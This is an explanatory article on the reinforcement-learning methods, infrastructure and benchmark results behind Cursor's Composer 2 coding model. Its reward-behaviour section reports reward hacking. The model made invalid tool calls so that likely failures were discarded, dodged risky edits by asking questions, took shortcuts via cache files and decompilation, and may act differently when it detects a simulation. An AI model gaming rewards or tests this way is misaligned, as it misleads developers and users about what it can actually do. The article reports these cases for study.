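The update in the last stage acts on the policy, π, the distribution from which the model picks each token. It depends on each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

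Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G),

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. If two of eight rollouts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25.

The software then moves the weights in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of rollout i | everything before it).

This is the policy gradient. The symbol ∇ means the change in the weights that would increase the quantity after it fastest, so ∇ log π is the change that makes a given token more likely. Multiplying by the advantage makes the tokens of good rollouts more likely and those of bad rollouts less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, even tokens from useless steps in a successful attempt. The method relies on these errors in assigning credit averaging out over many rollouts.

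Subtracting the group average makes the updates less noisy, but it also means the model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward. If the model solves a task 99 percent of the time, a group of eight rollouts will be all successes 92 percent of the time. This is a good reason to favor harder tasks as the model improves.

### Why Cursor doesn't rescale the advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, but Cursor left this step out. The table shows how the division affects three groups of eight rollouts.

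| Group | Rewards | Advantages | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half succeed | four 1, four 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| One fails | seven 1, one 0 | +0.125 and −0.875 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| All correct | four 1.00, four 0.99 | +0.005 and −0.005 | +1 and −1 |

In the last group, all eight rollouts solved the task, and a difference of 0.01 in reward might come from slightly longer output or style. The division gives this group as much influence as the group in which half the rollouts failed, instead of a hundredth as much. The model then learns as much from a trivial difference as from the difference between working and broken code, which Cursor calls a "degenerate case".

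The problem is worse for Cursor than for researchers who reward only correctness. With such rewards, a group of eight correct answers has a standard deviation of zero, so the normalized advantage is undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out. A program can skip such a group. Cursor also rewards style and brevity, so equally correct rollouts will rarely earn exactly equal rewards.

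Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had already proposed dropping the division because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. In the table, the division raises the sum of the advantages, ignoring signs, from 1.75 to 5.3 for the group with one failure and from 4 to 8 for the evenly split group. The group with one failure gains proportionally more but still has the smaller total, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, exaggerates when it says that the formula "shouts loudest" about nearly decided groups.

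According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p when groups are large and rewards are right-or-wrong. An improvement of one percentage point then counts five times as much at a success rate of 1 or 99 percent as at 50 percent. Extra weight on tasks that the model almost never solves might be useful, so this bias alone is a weaker reason to drop the division than Cursor's concern about groups in which every attempt is correct.

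### The dropped length term

GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens. Suppose a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.5. Each token gets −0.0005 if the rollout is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.00005 if it is 10,000 tokens long. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for failing by writing more. Among successful rollouts, shorter ones get a larger positive advantage per token.

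Liu and colleagues showed that this helps explain why models trained with GRPO write longer and longer answers, especially wrong ones. Other researchers had often taken the growing length as a sign of improving reasoning. When Liu and colleagues removed the two divisions, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. They call this version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

Cursor adopted both changes. A hidden incentive to make failures longer would waste a lot of compute when an agent may work for hundreds of steps. Cursor discourages long rollouts with an explicit, adjustable penalty.

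### Limiting how far the model moves

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that Dr. GRPO also removes a third component of GRPO, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the model in training. Cursor kept this penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary when a fixed rule checks the answers, because no learned scoring model can then become unreliable on unfamiliar output. Cursor doesn't explain its choice, but some of what it rewards, such as good communication, is hard to check with a fixed rule.

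The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. With q for the current policy and p for the reference,

KL(q ‖ p) = average of −log r over samples from q, where r = p/q.

The divergence is zero if the two are identical. Training maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Cursor doesn't disclose β or the reference model.

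Nobody can compute the divergence exactly for a language model, because there are far too many possible outputs. Developers estimate it from the rollouts they have, usually with one of two formulas:

k1 = −log r

k3 = (r − 1) − log r.

Both k1 and k3 give the right answer on average, because r averages 1 over samples from q, so adding r − 1 doesn't change the mean. When the two distributions are similar, r − 1 nearly cancels log r, which makes k3 much less noisy. Unlike k1, k3 also can't be negative. Many open-source training programs use k3 for these reasons.

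Cursor chose k1 because k3 becomes extremely noisy when the distributions are far apart. Cursor's example uses two bell curves of the same width. If both have a variance of 1 and their means differ by d, the variance of k1 is d² and the variance of k3 is e^(d²) − 1 − d².

| Distance between means, d | True KL divergence | Variance of k1 | Variance of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
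| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 50 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 8,093 |

Rare samples make k3 noisy when the reference gives them a far higher probability than the current policy does, because r is then enormous and a handful of them can dominate the estimate. k1 and k3 are equally noisy when d is about 1.1. Below that k3 is better, so Cursor's choice of k1 makes sense only if the model sometimes moves far from the reference. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, which Cursor cites for its argument against k3, says that simple sampling estimates like k1 also have high variance.

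A good estimate of the divergence also doesn't guarantee a good update. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tests both formulas in the two ways developers use them, subtracting the estimate from the reward and adding it to the loss, which the training software minimizes directly.

| Formula | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct on average, stable | Biased, unstable |
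| k3 | Biased, training collapsed | Biased, stable |

In the loss, k1 has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference model. Cursor's choice of k1 is therefore good only if k1 goes into the reward. The technical report doesn't say where Cursor put it, but a team that had studied the question this closely probably put it in the reward. Shah and colleagues used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so their stability results may not carry over to a model with a trillion parameters.

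None of these guarantees hold exactly for Composer. They assume the rollouts come from the current policy, but Cursor's system generates rollouts while updating the weights, so some samples come from slightly older versions of the model. Shah and colleagues did find that a KL penalty can help stabilize this kind of training.

### Self-summarization

Long coding jobs don't fit in the model's context window. Most harnesses deal with this by compaction, where they either have a model summarize the session or drop the oldest part. Either way, the agent may lose information it needs later.

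Composer learns during RL to summarize its own sessions. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a post by Cassano and Rush published two days before Composer 2's launch, describes the procedure. When a session reaches a set length, the harness inserts a request to summarize it. The model gets some space to think, writes the summary, and continues from it and a few facts about the state of the job, such as the current plan and the remaining tasks. This can happen several times on a hard task.

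In a training rollout, the model alternates between working and summarizing until it reaches a final result. Cursor scores only that result and applies the reward to every token the model wrote along the way, including the summaries. Suppose the summary in one rollout omits the cause of a bug, so the model spends its next stretch of work looking for the cause again and fails. In another rollout, the summary includes the cause and the model succeeds. The update makes the second kind of summary more likely, without anyone having to define a good summary. The model also learns to use its summaries better. Cassano said on the podcast that this method allowed training rollouts to run to millions of tokens, although the context window holds 200,000.

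Cursor compared self-summarization with a carefully tuned compaction prompt, which ran to thousands of tokens and had nearly a dozen sections on what to keep. Summaries made with that prompt averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries averaged about 1,000. In tests that forced a summary at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, Cassano and Rush report that self-summarization halved the error caused by compaction. Cursor ran these tests on its own benchmark and had trained Composer with the short prompt. The results show that training a model to summarize works better than giving it an elaborate prompt, but another company's model might do better with the long prompt than Composer did.

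The post's main example is a task from Terminal-Bench in which an agent has to make the game Doom run on an emulated MIPS processor. An early version of Composer 2 solved it in 170 turns, condensing more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 along the way. Cursor published one of the summaries, which lists the files the model had written and the errors it had fixed. At that point the game still crashed without drawing a frame, and the summary includes a suggestion to look for the trigger. According to the summary, the model had also rewritten parts of the task's supplied emulator, which kept running out of memory. Cursor doesn't say whether the final solution depended on those changes.

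The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes another training method that, like Cursor's, compresses an agent's history of tool use into summaries.

A single final reward doesn't show which part of a long rollout was responsible for the result. A good summary in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls. The error hardly affects the final reward, so the model barely learns from it.

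For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more targeted way to correct mistakes. The training software inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before a mistake and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. Cursor didn't use this method for Composer 2, so that model had only the final rewards to learn which steps in a long session mattered.

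### A penalty for effort

An agent that takes 20 steps to rename a variable is annoying, while one that takes 20 steps to track down a difficult bug may be doing well. Cursor therefore subtracts a penalty that rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

Here x is a weighted total of the rollout's effort, counting the tokens for thinking, tool calls, tool output and the final message, as well as the number of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q determine how sharply the curve bends. Cursor hasn't published the weights or the values of k and q.

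With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Its slope is 1/√(1 + x), so the penalty per extra unit of effort falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 99. A rollout with 99 units of effort receives a total penalty of 18, compared with 99 at a flat rate of 1 per unit. Setting q to 0 gives the flat rate.

Cursor would have to keep the penalty small relative to the reward for solving the task, or the model could score highest by giving up immediately. But even a small penalty favors the shortest rollout in a group of successful ones. According to the technical report, the model learned efficient habits from the penalty, such as making several tool calls at once. Unlike the token budgets Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, Cursor's formula also counts turns and tool calls, which make a developer wait longer.

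### Rewards for behavior, and how the model gamed them

Cursor added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for misusing its product's tools. One penalty applies when the model creates a to-do list and leaves items unfinished.

During training, the researchers watched for unwanted habits and added rewards to counter them. The technical report mentions two such habits. The model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor doesn't explain either habit, but both have plausible causes. Reasoning in a comment may still help the model solve the task, and the penalty may weigh those tokens less than ordinary thinking. A terminal can read, search and edit files, so a model that uses it well can do without the other tools.

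Both are mild forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Cursor gave clearer examples in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 26 March 2026), which describes a different kind of training that uses customers' sessions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and checks the new version on CursorBench and other tests before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. Each request produces only one rollout, so there is no group to compare it with, and the signal is noisy.

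The published results are for Composer 1.5. In a comparison between groups of users, the model's edits survived in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. Cassano said this method can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one long enough to give feedback.

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer gamed these rewards. In one, Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail because those failures then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

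In the other case, the reward depended partly on the quality of the model's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The problem was harder to notice because asking is often the right thing to do. Cursor changed the reward because the model would otherwise have edited less and less.

Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with in real-time RL because real users want working results. The second case doesn't support this very well, because Cursor caught the problem through its own monitoring and attributes it to a quirk in its reward function, which never discouraged avoiding edits.

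Composer 2.5 found more elaborate shortcuts in simulated tasks. In some of these, Cursor removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. Cursor reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another task decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing programming interface. Both shortcuts let the model earn the reward without practicing the skill the task was meant to teach. Cassano also said that models can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it, which is one reason Cursor makes its training sessions so similar to real ones.

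### Did RL teach the model anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a language model new abilities or only makes it more consistent at what it could already do. Cursor claims evidence of new abilities. On held-out tasks, both the average score and the best-of-K score, which counts only the best of K attempts at each task, rose throughout training. In the post introducing the technical report, Rush wrote that this suggests the model is "learning new solution paths rather than just concentrating on known ones".

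The opposing view comes mainly from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The models did better after RL when they had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more problems with 128 attempts before RL than after it. In another run, the success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

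An invented example with two tasks shows how this can happen and why the size of K matters. Before RL, the model solves one task 5 percent of the time and the other task 2 percent of the time. After RL, it solves the first task 60 percent of the time and never solves the second. The table gives the average share of the two tasks it solves.

| | 1 attempt | Best of 8 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
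| Before RL | 3.5% | 24% | 96% |
| After RL | 30% | 50% | 50% |

This model can no longer solve one task and can't solve any new ones, yet its average and best-of-8 scores have both risen. The loss shows up only in the best-of-128 score. Cursor doesn't say what K it used for its best-of-K score, so its result may be compatible with that of Yue and colleagues. The result supports Rush's conclusion about new solution paths only if K was large.

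On the podcast, Cassano came closer to the opposing view. He said that continued pretraining creates "a wider distribution that then reinforcement learning can then sharpen on", but he thought this best describes early RL and that reasoning develops later, with much more computation.

Composer might still be different. Yue and colleagues tested problems that a model answers in a single response, and suggested that interacting with an environment over many turns might get past the limit. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a set of documents. On 100 questions that required one search to build on another, the model solved 77 within 64 attempts before RL and 81 after, gaining five and losing one.

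Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion, but a difference of five to one could easily be chance. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the model gained three and lost three. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 1 percent chance per attempt would fail all 64 about half the time.

Researchers elsewhere also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning* says that these limits "remain largely unbreached", while *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that they can be exceeded.

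Cursor could settle the question for Composer 2 by running the model from just before RL and the finished model on the same held-out tasks, in the same harness, and publishing the share of tasks each solved within K attempts, for every K up to several hundred. If the two curves met or crossed, RL would mostly have made the model more reliable. If the finished model stayed ahead, Cursor could then examine the tasks that only it had solved. If the earlier model failed all of about 300 attempts at one of these tasks, Cursor could say with 95 percent confidence that its chance of solving the task was below 1 percent. Running the same test on the original Kimi K2.5 would show how much continued pretraining had widened the range of tasks the model could solve before RL began.

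## What computing systems did the training run on?

Cursor ran Composer 2's reinforcement learning (RL) on four services. One trained the model, one ran it to generate rollouts, one hosted the coding tasks, and one tested the model during training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the GPUs were in three regions and the CPUs in four. Fireworks AI ran the rollout service, so the copies of the model that generated training data ran in a different place and on different software from the copy being trained. Much of the engineering went into making the copies assign matching probabilities to each token.

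### Why the copies must agree

The policy gradient assumes that the rollouts come from the same model the trainer is updating. Suppose the inference copy gives a token a probability of 10 percent and the trainer's copy gives it 5 percent. The token then appears in the rollouts twice as often as the trainer's copy would produce it, so it counts double in the update. Developers often correct for this by multiplying the token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.5. The ratio is very large for some tokens, so developers cap it, which brings back part of the error. Cursor's main strategy was to keep the two copies similar.

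Disagreement between the trainer's copy of the model and the inference copy can also reinforce itself. When the trainer's copy already gives a token in a failed rollout a lower probability than the inference copy does, the update tends to widen the gap. *TRIAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process in 4-bit training of two Qwen models. In the larger model, such updates became more common while the two copies' probabilities still matched to within about 5 percent for over 90 percent of tokens. By the end of the run, the trainer's probability for one token in twenty was more than 50,000 times lower than the inference copy's.

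The copies can disagree because the inference servers have older weights than the trainer. They can also disagree with identical weights, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Training and inference software add numbers in different orders, and a large model does billions of additions. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said that programmers can force the same order everywhere, but that this might make the system two or three times slower. Cursor and Fireworks accepted a slowdown of a few percent to remove most of the difference.

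### Updating the model in the middle of a rollout

The simplest way to keep the weights in sync is for the inference servers and the trainer to take turns, with the servers generating a batch of rollouts and the trainer then updating the weights. Each waits while the other works, which leaves about half the hardware idle. This is especially wasteful for coding, because one attempt may finish quickly while another is still installing a package, as AI Engineer noted about the first Composer.

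Cursor ran training and generation at the same time. The drawback is that the weights may change several times before a long rollout ends. If a rollout takes 40 minutes and the trainer produces new weights every 10, the whole rollout would normally come from a version that was four updates old by the time it finished. Cursor's inference servers could load new weights partway through, so the last tokens came from a much newer version than the first.

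*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its system reached the same reward about twice as fast as one that alternated between generating rollouts and training, with 32 updates per batch of rollouts. With 64 updates per batch, the alternating system's training diverged. The speed comparison is partly an estimate, because Piché and colleagues simulated the alternating system with their own software. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also reports that the continuous method worked better and, unlike most other design choices, raised the performance a model could eventually reach.

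### Sending only the changes

The trainer produced a new set of weights every 5 to 15 minutes, so each set had to reach the inference servers quickly to be useful. Dzhulgakov said a full set was about one terabyte, which takes more than 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. At that speed, a server could spend nearly all its time receiving weights that were already out of date.

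Cursor sent only the differences between one version of the weights and the next. Each part of the training cluster kept a copy of what it had last uploaded, compared it with the new weights, and put the compressed changes in a shared folder on Amazon's S3 cloud storage. The inference clusters downloaded the changes and rebuilt the exact weights. Cursor says the changes came to "a handful of gigabytes", which would take a few seconds to send over the same connection.

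The changes are small even though RL updates all of the model's weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes this to rounding. The trainer keeps 32-bit weights but runs the model on 16-bit copies, which don't change until the weight has moved by about 1/256 of its value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical RL update is around 0.000003, so it would take roughly 26 updates in the same direction to change the 16-bit copy. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

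Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an example, not from the Composer 2 run, in which the average difference was 20.3 gibibytes for a 1,024-gibibyte model, or about 2 percent. That is several times Cursor's figure. Even fewer weights change visibly in formats with fewer than 16 bits, which might explain Cursor's smaller figure. Dzhulgakov said that new weights usually reached the other clusters in under a minute, and that a server paused for only about 30 seconds to swap them in.

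### Fireworks' clusters and Cursor's

Small updates also meant that the inference servers didn't have to be near the trainer. Training needs one large cluster with very fast internal connections, and Cassano said such clusters are hard to find. Inference can run on smaller groups of GPUs with no direct link to the training cluster. Cassano wrote on X that the run used three and sometimes four clusters "around the world". The technical report mentions only the US and Europe as locations for inference. When few customers were using Composer 1.5, Cursor also generated rollouts on some of the GPUs that served it.

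Fireworks supplied the inference software and worked with Cursor on distributing the weights, while Cursor ran the trainer and the task environments. Cassano said Cursor could have built its own inference system but preferred to have its engineers work on training. He also argued that efficient inference should need only a third as many GPUs as training, because a training step takes about three times as much computation as running the model. Dzhulgakov said inference conventionally gets the larger share, two-thirds of a cluster.

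Cursor had to divide a trillion-parameter model and very long rollouts among many GPUs in the training cluster. It spread the experts in each layer over groups of eight GPUs, and during RL it also split each long sequence over eight GPUs. Later tokens take more computation to process, so Cursor cut each sequence into 16 pieces and paired an early piece with a late one on each GPU. The first GPU got pieces 1 and 16, the second got 2 and 15, and so on. Before each step, Cursor also grouped rollouts of different lengths so that the GPUs finished at about the same time.

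### Replaying the router's choices

Even with identical weights, small rounding differences can have large effects in a mixture of experts. If two of Kimi K2.5's experts are almost tied for the last of the eight slots, a difference in the fifth decimal place can change which one the router picks. The trainer may then adjust an expert that wasn't used to generate the token.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, then ran the same text through training software. About 10 percent of the routers' decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer.

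Their remedy, which Cursor adopted, is router replay. The inference server records the experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still calculates its own scores, so the router continues to learn. In the version for Qwen models, the weight of expert i is

gᵢ = mᵢ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ mⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the trainer's score and mᵢ is 1 if the inference server used the expert and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a router picks two experts, and the trainer scores three candidates at 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00. The trainer would pick the first two, but if the inference server used the first and third, the trainer uses those, with weights of 73 and 27 percent.

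Ma and colleagues found that replay halved the divergence between the two programs, bringing it close to that of a model without experts. When they trained the Qwen model on software engineering tasks, the run without replay collapsed after about 90 steps, with a best score of 31.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The run with replay stayed stable and reached 38.6 percent. Replay made training 3.45 percent slower, but the slowdown depends on the software. *Relax* (2026) reports 1.9 percent on one system and 32 percent on another. For Kimi K2.5, the server has to record 480 expert numbers per token, eight for each of 60 layers.

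Cursor added a plausibility filter. If the trainer's router scores a recorded expert far below its own top-ranked experts, the trainer replaces that expert with one of the top-ranked ones. Cursor doesn't explain how such cases arise, but one likely cause is that the weights have changed since the server generated the token. Forcing the trainer to use an expert that its router now scores poorly could create a new mismatch. Cursor reports that the filter reduced the mismatch among the worst 1 percent of tokens, but it hasn't published the threshold or the size of the improvement.

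### Rounding to four bits

Cursor used 4-bit numbers for the experts' calculations to gain speed, although their much coarser rounding makes agreement harder. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company's GB300 chips can multiply 4-bit numbers six times as fast as 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers only twice as fast.

A 4-bit number in NVIDIA's NVFP4 format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. To cover other values, the software divides each block of 16 numbers by a shared scale, chosen so that the largest becomes 6. If the largest is 12, the scale is 2. The table shows what happens to four of the numbers.

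| Original | Divided by 2 | Rounded | Multiplied by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 5.2 | 2.6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The block's scale is an 8-bit number with limited precision and range, so NVFP4 adds a second, 32-bit scale. This normally covers a whole tensor (the table of numbers that a layer processes at once). Here the tensor holds the values for many tokens, and the 32-bit scale depends on the largest value in it.

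Cursor found two faults in this design. The first is that a token's rounding depends on the other tokens in the same batch. Suppose the tensor's scale is 1, and another token with a larger value joins the batch and raises the scale to 1.1. Our block now needs a scale of 2/1.1, or about 1.82, but the nearest 8-bit number is 1.875. The block's effective scale becomes 1.875 × 1.1, or about 2.06, and the 12 becomes 12.4, although nothing in the block has changed. The trainer and the inference servers group tokens differently, so they round the same token differently. Cursor says this made RL training diverge.

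The second fault is that later tokens can affect the trainer's calculations for earlier ones. The trainer processes a finished rollout all at once, so a large value at token 5,000 can change the rounding at token 10. The trainer's probability for token 11 then depends on text that didn't exist when the inference server generated that token. Cursor says this biases the gradient.

To fix this, Cursor gave each token its own 32-bit scale, which made each calculation take somewhat longer. *miniTE* (2026), a study by InfiX.ai and NVIDIA, supports the first part of Cursor's diagnosis. When the researchers changed the surrounding tokens, the results with per-token scales stayed identical to the last bit, while those with per-tensor scales changed in five of six trials.

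The same study casts some doubt on how serious the fault is. A run with per-tensor scales continued for 1,000 steps without collapsing and averaged 54.6 percent on five tests, against 56.4 for per-token scales and 58.8 for 16-bit training. That run used capped ratios to correct for mismatched probabilities, and its model and tasks were much smaller than Cursor's, so both findings may be right. *miniTE* also found that neither finer scales nor matched experts were enough to make the two programs agree.

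### A faulty division

GPUs offer both correctly rounded division and a faster, slightly inaccurate version. When Cursor used the fast version to convert numbers to NVFP4, training diverged after roughly a hundred steps. Cursor doesn't explain why, but rounding to 4 bits can magnify a tiny error. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2, while 2.5001 rounds to 3.

Fast division caused no such trouble with MXFP8, the 8-bit format that Cursor used to calculate gradients. MXFP8 has finer steps, so a wrong rounding causes a smaller error. Gradients also exist only in the trainer, so they don't have to match anything on the inference servers, and Cursor could accept a slower format there.

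Cursor published no curves from the failed runs, but others have followed its advice. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) cites Cursor's report as a reason for using per-token scales and describes turning off fast arithmetic so that the trainer and the inference server round identically. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewards stayed close to those of 16-bit training, although gradients still spiked occasionally.

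### The task environments

The coding environments also had to match Cursor's product, so that the model wouldn't learn tricks that work only in a simulation. Cursor ran the tasks on Anyrun, its internal platform for running untrusted code, which also runs the cloud agents it sells. Cassano said Cursor bought no ready-made environments from vendors, because public GitHub projects provide plenty once a model installs the software they need.

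Each environment was a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and memory, and could include a browser and a graphical desktop. One Anyrun cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 per second. Machines often use far more processor time and memory while starting up than afterward, so Anyrun placed new ones based on the actual load on the hardware.

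Anyrun could also save a machine's complete state, including its memory, or fork it into a second copy. When a training job failed, Cursor could restore a long rollout's environment instead of repeating hours of work. Several of the other services had partial or complete outages during the run without stopping the trainer.

An agent with a terminal and internet access could do damage outside its task, so all traffic from the machines went through a gateway called Anygress. The gateway enforced rules on each request and removed sensitive information from the headers. It redirected connections at the network level, so programs in the environment needed no special settings and ran much as they would on a developer's computer.

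Some of Composer's tools, such as searching code by meaning, depend on Cursor's servers. For these, Cursor ran a shadow copy of its production backend so the model could use the real tools without affecting the service customers relied on. Cursor sometimes deliberately departed from the product by removing tools or checking the model's tool calls more strictly, to teach the model to make them precisely.

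## How good was Composer 2, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Composer 2 was a strong coding model. On the benchmarks Cursor published, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and somewhat behind GPT-5.4. Press reports that it beat Opus 4.6 are true for Cursor's own benchmark but not for SWE-bench Multilingual, and on Terminal-Bench the result depends on which Opus score one uses. Most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. In May 2026 an independent test confirmed Cursor's Terminal-Bench score but found Composer 2 very weak on a set of hard software engineering tasks.

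### The three benchmarks

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 problems in nine programming languages, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. The agent gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and hidden tests then grade its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that in the original SWE-bench, some tests fail on the old code and must pass after the change, while others already pass and must keep passing. If any test fails, the problem counts as unsolved.

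Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers more kinds of work, including system administration, security and machine learning. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark's 89 handmade tasks, such as compiling a program or training a model from the command line. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated environment with the necessary software, a set of tests, and a sample solution that shows the task is possible.

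According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor finds the tasks for CursorBench, its private benchmark, with a tool called Cursor Blame. The tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it. In the version Cursor used for Composer 2, the median task involves 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The prompts are shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks.

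SiliconANGLE (2026) gives an average of 352 changed lines across eight files. That is nearly twice the median, so some very large tasks must be raising the average. Changed lines are also only a rough guide to difficulty, since renaming a common function can change hundreds of lines and a very hard bug may need a one-line fix.

### An example task

One CursorBench task is the retry-loop bug, in which a scoring job reported three failures although its second and third attempts had succeeded. The published version of the prompt is only about 250 characters long.

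The loop contains a `using` declaration, a fairly new JavaScript feature that automatically closes a resource at the end of a code block. Version 0.20.2 of esbuild translated this into older JavaScript syntax that stores any error, closes the resource, and then rethrows the error. When a later attempt succeeded, this code rethrew the first attempt's error, so the loop counted the success as a failure.

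A developer could reasonably fix the bug by upgrading esbuild, changing its settings so that it leaves `using` alone, or closing the resource by hand. A test written for only one of these fixes would reject the others. Cursor criticizes public benchmarks for this problem but says little about how CursorBench handles it.

Some prompts are even shorter. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cursor's testing, mentions one consisting of a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) and the word "fix". In another task, the model has to design a detector for a subtle fault in hundreds of chat responses.

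Cursor also has smaller tests of behavior, such as whether a model answers a question without editing code and how it handles interruptions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives no scores for them in its results section.

### The scores

The table shows the main results, in percent. Where there are two numbers, the first is from Cursor's own run and the second is from the model's developer. The exception is Opus on Terminal-Bench, where Cursor took the first number from the benchmark's official leaderboard.

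| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 / 77.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |

Composer 2 scored 17 points higher than Composer 1.5 on CursorBench, 14 higher on Terminal-Bench and 8 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. This comparison is the most reliable in the table because Cursor ran both models itself in the same harness.

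### Did it beat Opus 4.6?

VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* said in its headline that the model beat Opus 4.6. Composer 2 led Opus 4.6 by 3.1 points on CursorBench but trailed it on SWE-bench Multilingual, by 2.1 points in Cursor's own runs or 4.1 using Anthropic's score.

Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, which is in the middle of the published scores for Opus. The Opus scores vary with the harness and with the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

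| Who reported the score | Harness | Effort | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
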